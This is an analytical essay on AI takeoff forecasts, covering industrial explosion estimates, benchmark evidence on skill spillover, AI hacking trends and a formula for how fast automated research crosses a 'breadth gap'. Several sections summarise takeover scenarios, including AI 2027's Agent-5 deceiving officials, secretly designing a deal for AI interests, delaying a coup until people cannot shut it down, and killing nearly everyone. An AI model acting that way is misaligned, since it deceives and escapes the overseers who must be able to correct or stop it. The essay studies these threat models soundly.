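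Forecasts usually combine three mechanisms: AI designs robots and writes their control software, it tells human workers what to do, and eventually robots build more robots. But some ways of gaining power need no factories, so a forecast of danger doesn't always depend on the step from cognitive work to factories.

### What automating remote work could do alone

In Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*, Matthew Barnett estimates how much output would grow if AI did all the work that people can do remotely and none of the rest. According to a critical reply, *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, he used GPT-4o to classify tasks, found that people can do about 34% of them remotely, and assumed that AI could automate roughly those. The economy doubles in size in his most conservative scenario and grows more than tenfold in the one he thinks more likely.

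The result depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between remote and other tasks, which Barnett thinks is probably high. The table shows how much more remote work AI would have to supply, using the constant-elasticity formula from the Full Takeoff Model. The calculation gives remote tasks a 34% weight and assumes that nobody changes jobs.

| Elasticity | To double output | To raise output tenfold |
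|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | impossible (the limit is about 1.5 times) | impossible |
| 1 | about 8 times as much | about 870 times as much |
| 2 | about 5 times as much | about 54 times as much |

A doubling of output is fairly plausible. Even with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, output could rise about 2.3 times if the replaced workers moved to physical jobs. A tenfold increase needs an elasticity above about 0.8, which is higher than most estimates economists use.

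Barnett bases his view of the elasticity on the shift to remote work, when office workers moved their meetings online and remote work replaced some in-person work. That is weak evidence that fifty times as much remote work could make up for a shortage of nurses and lorry drivers.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) get a much smaller figure in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. They model AI taking over a growing share of cognitive work, with displaced workers having to search for jobs in other occupations, while Barnett calculates the gain once AI has taken over all remote work. Both could be right, but a forecaster who expects explosive growth by 2030 would need to explain how the economy gets from partial automation to the full automation of remote work so quickly.

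### From human hands to robot factories

Forethought's researchers call the physical counterpart of an intelligence explosion an industrial explosion. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide it into three phases: first AI directs human workers, then robots and factories produce more robots and factories, and finally machines build things with atomic precision.

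The first phase needs no advanced robots. In the *AI 2027* scenario, a superintelligent AI called Agent-5 manages the construction of factories in special economic zones in 2028, giving displaced workers detailed instructions through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. The idea is that such guidance could make an ordinary worker much more productive.

It is uncertain how much AI direction could raise workers' output. A reader of Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, by Hadshar and Davidson, passed on David Manheim's objection that its estimate relies too heavily on worker quality following a normal distribution. Under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 30% of the average, for example, a one-in-a-thousand worker would produce only about twice as much as an average one. If a few workers are many times better than average, as Manheim thinks the data suggest, AI direction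 could raise output far more. This assumes that the best workers' advantage comes from knowledge, which an AI could pass on, rather than manual skill.

This phase also requires broad skills, so an AI that was superb only at AI research couldn't carry it out. An AI that runs a building site has to know how to order valves, schedule concrete and respond when a welder gets hurt. Much of this work is undocumented, so, as Reed argued, AI companies have no record of it to learn from.

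Robot control software is much closer to AI research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in the *From AGI to Superintelligence* chapter of *Situational Awareness* that robot hardware is well on its way to being solved, and that the remaining problem is mainly machine learning, which hundreds of millions of automated AI researchers would probably solve. He acknowledges that there is no dataset of robot actions comparable to the internet's text, and that physical tests are slower than simulations. He also expects that producing the first robots will take time, before they can help build factories. He thinks these obstacles might cause a delay of a few years at most.

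If robotics is mainly an algorithms problem, it is one of the better cases for spillover, because automated researchers would be working in their own field. The limit of a few years has less support. It is Aschenbrenner's judgement about how long several slow physical processes would take, and he gives no estimate for any of them.

### How quickly could robots build robots?

Once robots can build robots and factories, those robots and factories can be used to produce still more of both. Davidson and MacAskill think the case for this kind of feedback is stronger in physical industry than in software. One reason to agree is that a second copy of a factory is about as useful as the first, unlike a second copy of an idea, which adds nothing.

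Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses standard data on US industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. *AI 2027* reaches a similar figure by comparison with car factories, which produce roughly their own weight in cars in less than a year. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* starts from existing robots and analyzes how production could grow if demand jumped as it did for weapons in the Second World War or for drones in Ukraine.

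| Source | What doubles | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Today's human economy | about 20 years |
| Binder | A fully automated economy | about 1 year |
| *AI 2027* | The robot economy in its special zones, if it didn't trade | about 1 year |
| Epoch AI | Production of established types of robot after a jump in demand | 10–16 months |
| Epoch AI | Production of four-legged robots after a jump in demand | 5–8 months |
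| Davidson and MacAskill | The physical economy at its fastest | possibly a week |

Epoch AI's figures are the closest to observation, but they cover only one product, and other industries supply its steel, motors and chips. For an economy to double every year, those industries have to double too. The car-factory comparison has the same problem, since a car factory doesn't make its own steel or machine tools.

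Construction times also matter. Epoch AI reports that building a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months in China, and sometimes as little as 6 to 9, but more than two years in most Western countries. If an industry is to double every year and its factories take two years to build, it must always have three times its existing capacity under construction, because capacity has to quadruple by the time today's new sites open. If factories take six months, it needs only about 40% of its existing capacity under construction.

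*AI 2027* avoids much of this delay by assuming that existing factories are converted, as governments converted them in the Second World War. Its special economic zones produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028, about a year after superintelligence arrives. In Epoch AI's most comparable historical cases, mobilisation multiplied the growth rate of production by 1.4 to 2.2. *AI 2027* needs a larger increase, and attributes the difference to superintelligent management.

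Even a robot industry that doubles every year would take a while to transform a country. If it starts at 1% of the size of the economy, it needs about seven years to match the economy's size.

The weekly doubling times are much more speculative, and the evidence for them comes largely from biology. *AI 2027* notes that some plants and insects double in weeks and bacteria in hours, and imagines algae-like machines that double twice a day. Hadshar and Davidson apparently treat the fastest doubling times in nature as a limit. One of their readers objected that evolution may not have found the fastest possible replicator, just as a cheetah's speed doesn't limit how fast a robot can run. But an insect builds itself from materials it finds around it, and nobody knows how to design a factory that does the same.

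### Factories before superintelligence

The forecasts discussed so far put superintelligence before the industrial explosion. The August 2026 post *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) reverses that order. In its timeline, AI soon automates AI research and becomes generally capable, but it learns too slowly to invent superintelligence, so it expands industry first.

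The argument is that AI systems think quickly but learn slowly. They can already produce text 100 to 1,000 times as fast as people, but they acquire deep new skills only when a company builds the next model, which takes weeks or months. Automated researchers could find whatever the current model does badly, create training tasks for it and train a successor. That would eventually teach AI almost any job, but it would still be slow because most of the time is spent waiting for chips to finish the training, rather than on work done by people.

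More chips would speed this up, but the post's author expects growth in computing power to slow sharply from about 2032, partly because of a shortage of the machines that print the most advanced chips. A commenter on the post attributes more than 90% of progress in algorithms to growing computing power. If that's right, better algorithms wouldn't make up for the slowdown. Robots then provide the next large increase in chips.

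| Stage | Length | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates the building of its successors | — | 2028–2032 |
| Robots become useful for most work | 2–3 years | 2030–2034 |
| Human industry converts to making robots, until the robot industry can match its capacity to build chips | 3–5 years | 2034–2039 |
| The robot industry doubles every year and expands chip production a thousandfold | about 10 years | 2044–2050 |

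With a thousand times as many chips, building a new model would take a thousandth of the time, and the research that leads to superintelligence would take months instead of centuries. If the doubling time in the last stage were two years instead of one, a thousandfold expansion would take 20 years and end between 2054 and 2060.

In this version, AI closes the breadth gap one skill at a time. It then reaches full cognitive automation, and perhaps full automation, well before it is vastly better than people. Like Erdil and Barnett, the author thinks the pace depends heavily on chips.

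The author offers these dates as an upper bound and gives a 50% chance that takeoff happens by 2032, before any slowdown, because someone could invent a faster way of learning at any time. Readers disputed the slow start. One expected investors and governments to pay for mass production of robots before AI made them profitable, as they have with data centres. Another pointed out that robots are already a $50 billion industry. The author replied that chips went through the same sequence, because AI data centres existed before ChatGPT but spending still took several years to reach a trillion dollars a year. The comparison supports a delay of some years between demand and supply, but not the claim that AI would make no major discoveries in the meantime.

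### What the scenarios argue and what they narrate

*AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* both describe a path from superintelligence to control of the world, but they support different parts of it. *AI 2027* argues for its robot doubling times in a separate box but presents the politics as a story. It says that its account by this point is a guess at the strategy of systems better than the best people in most domains, and compares this to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

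In the version of the story where the race continues, Agent-5 first wins the trust of officials. In 2028 it persuades the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while China's AI makes the same argument to Beijing about the US. Both countries arm, then make a deal that their AIs have secretly designed to serve the AIs' own interests. They hand control to a joint successor AI, which kills nearly everyone in 2030.

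The scenario closes the breadth gap in a single sentence. In November 2027, Agent-5 is superhuman at AI research and hasn't had explicit training in most other fields, but it can quickly teach itself to exceed top experts from easily available materials. The half jump in Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast rests on the same assumption. The scenario shows what would follow if the assumption were true, but gives no additional evidence for it.

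*Situational Awareness* argues throughout, mostly by analogy. In its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's lead over Iraq in 1991. The coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while at least 20,000 Iraqis died. He thinks billions of automated scientists could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.

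The Gulf War, which Aschenbrenner uses as an analogy, is good evidence that an army with much better equipment can win quickly. But the coalition had already built that equipment and trained people to use it. A country with superintelligence would have to turn designs into working weapons, which takes tests, materials and factories, so the analogy applies only after that industrial step. Aschenbrenner also mentions Cortés, who conquered the Aztec empire with about 500 Spaniards, but Cortés had many thousands of local allies, and smallpox had killed much of the opposing population.

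The industrial step could also change who wins. Davidson and MacAskill consider whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still achieve industrial dominance. Aschenbrenner notes that over the previous decade China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total. A country that is a year behind in AI research but builds factories twice as fast might overtake the leader if power comes from physical production, but probably not if it comes from software.

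*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes how the leader might prevent this. A country that automates AI research could widen a small lead, use it to interfere with rivals' AI development, and only then build up economic, industrial and military superiority. Because the interference would come before the industrial buildup, it would have to rely on abilities that AI acquires early.

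### Which strategic abilities need breadth?

Of the abilities in these scenarios, hacking is the closest to AI research. Both involve reading and writing code, and an attack gives clear feedback because it either works or fails. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 is already a superhuman hacker when it becomes a superhuman AI researcher in September 2027, three months before the scenario's date for superintelligence at every cognitive task. It also runs its company's cybersecurity. Governments have begun to treat hacking ability as strategic. Binder reports that the US government temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, days after its release, because of its hacking abilities.

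Aschenbrenner thinks cognitive work alone might be enough for strategic power. He suggests the first superintelligences could shut down an opponent's military by hacking it, even before they were widely deployed. But some of his other examples need a lot of hardware, such as sensors that find the quietest submarines, millions of tiny drones that sabotage nuclear forces, and thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. An attempt to disable a nuclear deterrent would also have to succeed almost completely the first time, because a few surviving submarines could retaliate.

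Persuasion seems to need much more breadth, since it depends on knowing what particular people want and fear. But a takeover might not require exceptional skill at it. The short summary of *AI 2027* describes an AI using superhuman planning and persuasion to ease its adoption in government, but also notes that officials already wanted to deploy the AI because of the race with China. According to the full scenario, the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. On this account, an AI wouldn't need to outdo the best diplomats if the people it advised already had reasons to trust it.

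It is less clear how far skill at AI research would carry over to planning. Running a large AI research programme involves allocating resources, spotting failures and coordinating thousands of agents, which should help with planning other things. But military and political planners also face opponents who hide their intentions, and they may have only one chance to find out whether a plan works. A research system could therefore be excellent at organising but poor at strategy. It might also need people for physical steps, though Aschenbrenner points out that an AI could simply pay them.

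A system that combined superhuman hacking with ordinary political skill and the ability to hire people could be dangerous even if it couldn't do most jobs. A forecaster worried about such a system doesn't need to assume full cognitive automation or any factories. The danger could come before TED-AI, and a wide breadth gap would give less protection than the economic models suggest.

Keeping power is harder than seizing it. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup in December 2027, but people could probably still shut it down, so it waits. Its successor attacks only in 2030, when robots can run the economy without people. An AI that shut down a country's power grid in 2027 would also have cut off the power to its own chips, unless human allies kept the power stations running.

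### Who gains power when only software improves?

Ryan Greenblatt and Alex Mallen consider whether AI could become able to take over before its developers had used it to raise chip production to more than ten times the existing trend. They call an AI "takeover-capable" if it would have more than a 25% chance of succeeding in a world where nobody else had powerful AI, including by helping its developers or a foreign government seize power. If AI that dominates top human experts arrives before 2040, they think there is about a 75% chance that developers could build a takeover-capable AI without that expansion, and about a 60% chance that they would.

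Chips matter in these forecasts because expanding production would involve the rest of the world. Suppose OpenAI sold its AI's labour to ASML, the Dutch company that makes machines for printing advanced chips. Everyone would see that AI was transforming industry, new chip factories would take years to build, and ASML and the Dutch government could demand a say in what happened next. If progress came from software alone, a single company might gain decisive power before outsiders understood what it had. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) also links the distribution of power to whether the feedback loop runs through software, chip technology or chip production.

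Greenblatt gives a software intelligence explosion roughly a 50% chance of being feasible, but it is only one way to avoid the chip expansion. A single jump in research speed, a large algorithmic advance, or buying more of the chips that factories can already make could also be enough. One reader thought the estimates were too high, because AI has so far improved through more chips and better algorithms together, and saw no reason for algorithms to start contributing more than chips just as AI became dangerous.

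Another commenter questioned the definition of "takeover-capable", arguing that existing AI might already qualify because a company guaranteed no competition would have an enormous advantage over everyone else. Greenblatt suggested asking instead whether human institutions could still prevent a takeover by acting within a few months, which makes the threshold depend on governments as well as on AI.

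The 60% estimate also starts from AI that dominates top experts, so it leaves out the narrower hacking AI described above. It does include the possibility that developers buy many more chips without building new factories. When Greenblatt and Mallen wrote, AI chips took up about 15% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the leading chip manufacturer. AI developers could together have obtained nearly seven times as many chips by outbidding phone makers and other customers. This would have given ASML much less bargaining power than orders for new factories would.

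## Do research skill and other skills rise together in current AI systems?

Researchers can look for spillover by comparing how much each new model improves at research with how much it improves at unrelated work such as law or design. New models tend to improve at almost everything at once, but that could happen even if skill in one field never helped in another.

### One number for many skills

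The best evidence that skills rise together comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is by comparing models tested on several of them. A model gets a higher index by doing well on harder benchmarks.

Epoch AI also compared how different benchmarks rank the same models, using a rank correlation where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A coding test therefore predicts how models rank on a mathematics test almost as well as another mathematics test does.

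Another approach is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation between models. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captures about half the variance, and its main weights are all positive and fairly similar. The second is borderline significant, and the rest look like noise. Many models hadn't taken every test, so the analysis filled each gap using the five most similar models, which may make the scores look more alike than they are.

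Other researchers have found different numbers of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two 2023 studies, in which Burnell and colleagues found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and Ilic found only one. It suggests such conflicts arise partly because the tests don't cover enough abilities.

Epoch AI's index can't settle whether research skill and other skills rise together, because Epoch AI designed it to capture what the benchmarks have in common. It gives more weight to benchmarks that better reflect this common element, and Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on the index despite being very good in its own field.

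### Why a shared trend proves little

Each generation of models is usually trained with more computing power, better algorithms and more data than the last, which improves many skills at once. Suppose a company trains a system on both chess and translation, using ten times as much computing power each year. Its scores on both would rise together, even if practising chess never improved its translations.

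Epoch AI gives a real example of the problem. METR has measured time horizons for models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Models that far apart would rank in the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

A standard formula shows how much of a correlation a shared trend might explain. If two benchmarks have a correlation of *r* with each other, and each has a correlation of *d* with release date, the correlation that remains after allowing for release date is

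(*r* − *d*²) / (1 − *d*²)

Epoch AI's 0.68 would fall to 0.5 if *d* were 0.6, and to about 0.1 if *d* were 0.8. These values of *d* are only illustrations. The correction could also remove too much, because if better research skill improved everything else, those improvements would also appear as a trend over time.

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at everything, and developers can improve the model only by raising that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each of them because customers want them all. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities somebody has. A company could therefore add skills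 one at a time until its AI could do most jobs, even if none of those skills helped with the others.

The breadth gap would be close to zero in the deep world. In the contingent world, as Epoch AI puts it, "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for", so automated researchers would have to work on each skill separately.

Epoch AI's second component is weak evidence for the contingent world. Models score high on it if they are good at tasks such as operating a computer but worse at video and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest-scoring were all OpenAI's. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, but this hadn't made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

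The difference had shrunk by the time of Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026). Claude models were still better at software engineering than their general index would predict, but Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of it in mathematics. Coding skill may have begun to help with mathematics, or Anthropic may have trained its models on more mathematics. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing what was in the training data.

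### Where skills came apart in 2026

Comparing two versions of one company's model avoids some of the problems with long trends. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, about two and a half months after GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, measured both models in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's own results on professional tasks.

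| Test | What it covers | Change from GPT-6 Astra | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | Many evaluations combined, including science and factual knowledge | +5 points | Artificial Analysis |
| Coding Agent Index | Coding by an AI that works through tasks on its own | no change | Artificial Analysis |
| Agents' Last Exam | 122 professional assignments with several steps, with partial credit | +5.2 points | IBTimes UK |
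| GDPval v2 | Longer projects in consulting, finance and design | +6.2 points | IBTimes UK |

Points on different tests aren't comparable, but office skills clearly improved without any measured improvement in coding. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public OpenAI model that the company rates "High" for AI self-improvement, its category for the ability to speed up the development of new AI. So research ability and office skills may well have risen together in this release.

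However, OpenAI trained the model to follow the templates that professionals supply for slides, spreadsheets and documents, so at least some of its improvement in office work came from training on office work, as in the contingent world.

Models' skill levels are also uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The same model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It took about 40 minutes per task in a simulation, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

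This is a strange order to learn things in by human standards, but some of the difference comes from the tests. A score of 70% on a hard test can show more skill than 98% on an easy one, and scoring rules differ too. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62.5% on AA-AnalystAgent, which asks questions about real spreadsheets and reports. A question counts as correct only if the model answers it correctly on all five attempts. If the model were equally likely to get every question right and its attempts were independent, 91% accuracy on a single attempt would give that score.

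Strict scoring is still closer to what an employer needs, since a bookkeeper who gets 9% of the figures wrong would soon lose the job. Research can tolerate more errors, because running an experiment usually exposes a wrong guess about it. Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they don't know the answer to a factual question, and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 59%. A model with that habit could be a useful researcher but a very unreliable source of medical advice.

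AI has made some progress in the kind of engineering that a reader of the AI Futures Project's April update doubted it would soon be able to do. InfoCity reports that GPT-6.2 Astra modelled a car's suspension on a mountain road and prepared full drawings and a parts list for a radio-controlled car. This is one unscored demonstration, and a toy car is much simpler than a machine with hundreds of custom parts, but examples like this make it hard to argue that AI lacks the skill altogether. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 79 on an early Artificial Analysis test of how well language models plan and act in the physical world. Artificial Analysis is adding harder tasks because the best models can already do most of the basic ones.

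Learning on the job is a better candidate for a missing skill. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a benchmark that uses a complex board game to test whether AI learns from experience. The first results, which came before both versions of GPT-6 Astra, suggested that it struggles to. Kokotajlo had said that AI might not need to overcome this limitation before it speeds up research dramatically. If he is right, research skill could rise a long way while this ability lags.

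### Did hacking skill follow from coding skill?

Hacking is a good test of whether research skill spills over to other tasks because it is so close to AI research. The Information reports that OpenAI has focused so heavily on coding partly because it hopes to automate research. If AI systems got better at hacking only when companies trained them for it, there would be little reason to expect research skill to carry over to law or medicine.

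OpenAI's safety ratings are consistent with hacking skill growing out of coding skill. OpenAI first built safeguards for a "High" level of hacking ability into its coding model GPT-5.3 Codex. In March 2026, it extended them to a general-purpose model (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026). In July, it treated all three sizes of GPT-5.6 as High in hacking but rated none of them High in AI self-improvement (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). By November, it had rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" in hacking, the level above High.

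On OpenAI's own scale, strong hacking ability arrived months before strong research ability. The company chose both thresholds, so the order might partly reflect where it set them. But the ratings fit the scenarios in which AI becomes strategically dangerous before it can automate research, let alone all other tasks.

Comparing a model's gains in hacking with its gains in general coding could help show whether its developer trained it specifically for hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. On that index, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. If Mythos Preview was also about seven months ahead in general coding, general progress would be enough to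 explain its jump in hacking, whereas if its coding was on trend, specific training in hacking becomes more likely.

Even within hacking, skills improved unevenly. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at exploiting known weaknesses in software, but it was unclear whether the model was much better at finding new ones, which earlier models already did well. The lead maintainer of curl, one of the world's most heavily audited pieces of software, saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more than earlier tools had.

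The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete by themselves. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that this length doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. AISI's estimate three months earlier was eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded both trends, and AISI says it isn't clear whether this is a new, faster trend. Lyptus Research, a safety research company, tested models with ten security professionals and found a similar rate. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus found a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, compared with every 9.8 months over the whole period since 2019.

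Like the correlations between benchmarks, these trends could have a shared cause. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, another AISI study, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It found that they did steadily better when given more computing power to work on a task, with no sign of levelling off, so a model's measured hacking skill depends partly on the tester's budget. More computing power also helps with coding and mathematics, so hacking skill could rise alongside those skills without being caused by them.

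Persuasion would be a stricter test because it has much less in common with coding. If a model became much more persuasive after extra training on AI research alone, that would be strong evidence for spillover. Comparing a company's successive chatbots can't provide this evidence, because companies also train them on people's ratings of their answers. People may well give higher ratings to answers that persuade them, so this training, rather than greater general intelligence, could explain why a newer chatbot is more persuasive.

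### Research automation and adoption elsewhere

AI companies report how much of their own research they have automated, but their figures may not be directly comparable with measures of AI's slower spread through the rest of the economy. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic reported that its AI led 26% of its research and development in August.

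OpenAI's claim falls well short of automated research. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, people still set priorities, assess results and decide what to develop or release. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* says that the company's figures measure how much work it hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Neither company's measure covers how well the same systems would do outside AI research.

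In other work, AI seems to be changing what people do more than replacing them. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelancing platform Upwork published in November 2026, found that as AI use grew, clients asked for AI in more kinds of freelance work, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. The additional hours suggest that clients were paying people to work with AI. OpenAI sells AI to these clients, so it has an interest in the result, but the finding is plausible.

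None of this shows that AI couldn't have done more of the freelancers' work, because adoption depends partly on price. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of OpenAI's November models, matched GPT-6 Astra on its general index at about 15% of the cost per task. A firm that found Astra too expensive in September might have bought Sol in November, raising adoption even though the best available AI was no more capable at that firm's tasks.

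Spending can also make AI look more capable than it is. After Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, 21 notable organisations reported 142% more serious software vulnerabilities in April 2026 than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. Epoch AI thinks much of this increase might come from extra spending, since Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities if somebody had paid for the search.

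The companies' figures for research automation also measure adoption, and an AI company can put a new model to work on its own research much sooner than other organisations can adopt it. The difference between 26% at Anthropic and a much lower share elsewhere therefore comes from both a difference in AI's abilities and a difference in how quickly organisations change. If we treated all of it as a breadth gap, we would overestimate how much more capable AI has to become.

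### An experiment that would measure spillover

A developer could test directly whether research skill spreads to other work by making three copies of one model. It would train one only on AI research tasks, give another the same amount of training on a broad mix of work, and leave the third unchanged. It would then test all three on jobs left out of both kinds of training, such as drafting contracts or planning a hospital's staffing. If the research-trained copy beat the unchanged one, the difference would be spillover from research training. Comparing the research-trained copy with the broadly trained one would show how much more the developer could gain by training for other work directly.

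Surge AI's experiment with office tasks was similar, but it tested transfer in the opposite direction.

The developer would need a common scale to compare gains across fields. One option is the method in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, which keeps the general index's estimates of how hard each benchmark is but calculates a model's ability from one field's benchmarks. Another is to express each gain as the increase in training compute that would have produced it. Suppose training on research improved the model's research as much as ten times the compute would have, and its legal work as much as twice the compute would have. The legal gain would then be about 0.3 of the research gain on a logarithmic scale. Takeoff models that place every task on one scale of effective compute assume this ratio is 1.

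Forecasts also rely on a second route, in which automated researchers find training methods that improve every skill. To test this, the developer could train two models with the same data and computing power, only one of them using a method that AI had found while trying to improve AI research. If the method helped as much with law as with research, the single scale would be a reasonable simplification for algorithmic improvements, even if practice at research taught the model nothing about law.

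The hardest part is finding tests that the training didn't cover. Epoch AI suggests using an unusual benchmark that no model has seen and checking whether scores on it rise with general capability. It admits that outsiders don't know what counts as unusual, because they don't know what was in the training data. AI companies do know, so they are in a much better position to run the experiment. They could start with small models, which are cheap to train, but they would need to repeat the experiment at several sizes, because larger models might transfer what they learn more easily.

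## How much do the forecasts change if general ability is further away?

Nobody has measured how much a gain in research skill carries over to law, medicine or engineering, so forecasters have to choose a breadth gap without data. How much that choice matters depends mainly on *r*, the returns to research. If research speeds up as software improves, an AI company could cross even a wide gap in a year or two. If research slows down, each tenfold improvement in software takes longer than the last, and the date of full cognitive automation depends heavily on the gap's width.

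### A formula for the crossing time

Suppose AI has just automated AI research and the company's stock of chips stays fixed. In the growth equation behind the software models, the level of software, *S*, then grows at a rate of *a* × *S*^(λ − β). *S* equals 1 at the moment of automation, *a* is the growth rate at that moment, λ measures the returns to extra research effort, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

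Let *G* be the natural logarithm of the software gain needed to cross the breadth gap, which is about 2.3 for each order of magnitude. Each small step towards *G* takes a time equal to its size divided by the current growth rate. Adding up the steps gives

crossing time = (1 − e^(−(λ − β) × *G*)) / (*a* × (λ − β))

When λ equals β, the growth rate never changes and the crossing time is simply *G*/*a*.

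The next table uses illustrative values of 0.5 for β and 5.5 a year for *a*. Software efficiency has recently grown about threefold a year, a continuous rate of 1.1, and *a* is 5.5 on the assumption that automated research goes five times as fast. Since *r* is λ/β, each value of *r* fixes λ.

| Software gain needed | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 orders of magnitude | 1.2 years | 0.8 years | 0.7 years |
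| 4 orders of magnitude | 3.6 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |
| 6 orders of magnitude | 8.4 years | 2.5 years | 1.4 years |
| 8 orders of magnitude | 18 years | 3.3 years | 1.5 years |
| Any gap, however wide | no limit | no limit | at most 1.8 years |

With an *r* of 1.2, each order of magnitude takes about a fifth less time than the one before. The first takes four and a half months, the sixth takes six weeks, and the total never exceeds 1.8 years, however many there are. With an *r* of 0.7, each takes about 40% longer than the one before, so the first takes six months and the sixth takes almost three years. Widening the gap from two orders of magnitude to six therefore adds eight months with an *r* of 1.2 and more than seven years with an *r* of 0.7.

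A wide gap can take much longer to cross if *r* is only slightly above 1. At *r* = 1.05, the upper limit is more than seven years, instead of 1.8 years.

The starting speed matters too, because doubling *a* halves every number in the table. With an *r* of 1.2, a gap of two orders of magnitude would take about 20 months to cross at the slow end of Davidson and Houlden's range for the initial speedup, and less than six weeks at the fast end. Tripling the gap would only double the time. If *r* is well above 1, the forecast depends more on the starting speed than on the breadth gap.

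Few people can be that confident. If β stays at 0.5, closing a gap of two orders of magnitude takes less than two years for every value of *r* that Davidson and Houlden consider. But they put about a third of their probability on values of *r* at which closing a gap of six orders of magnitude takes more than five years.

The odds may also depend on when research automation happens. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which announced the AI Futures Model, reports that 17% of Lifland's simulations speed up at least as sharply as *AI 2027*, compared with 35% of those that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. It explains that settings that make automation powerful early also tend to make it powerful later. The breadth gap would then matter least if research automation came soon. Kokotajlo isn't sure that earlier automation means a faster takeoff. Part of him expects a late takeoff to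 be extremely fast, because companies would have had longer to accumulate chips.

### How wide are the gaps that forecasters use?

The published breadth gaps use different units, but they can be roughly converted. Davidson and Houlden assume that the median researcher at a leading AI company is about the thousandth best in the world, so moving from the median researcher to the best is a thousandfold rise in rank. They also use Greenblatt's estimate that a hundred-million-fold rise in rank takes about six orders of magnitude of effective compute. On these figures, the thousandfold rise takes about 2.25 orders of magnitude of effective compute.

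*AI 2027* assumes exactly this distance for breadth. In the AI Futures Model, the same jump takes from 1.6 orders of magnitude with Kokotajlo's August settings to 2.3 with Lifland's December settings. The agreement is encouraging, but the estimates aren't independent, since Davidson and Houlden thank both Greenblatt and Lifland for their comments. The estimate about ranks is also a guess.

The Full Takeoff Model has the narrowest gap, about one order of magnitude when its tasks are evenly spaced. *Monte Carlo analysis*, a page of results on the model's website, gives 2042.9 as the median year in which AI can readily automate all research on AI software and chips, and 2043.3 as the median year for all cognitive tasks. This difference of about five months is the closest any of the models comes to a simulated breadth gap, although each median comes from a different run. The lead is much longer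 at 20% automation, which research reaches 1.6 years before the rest of the economy.

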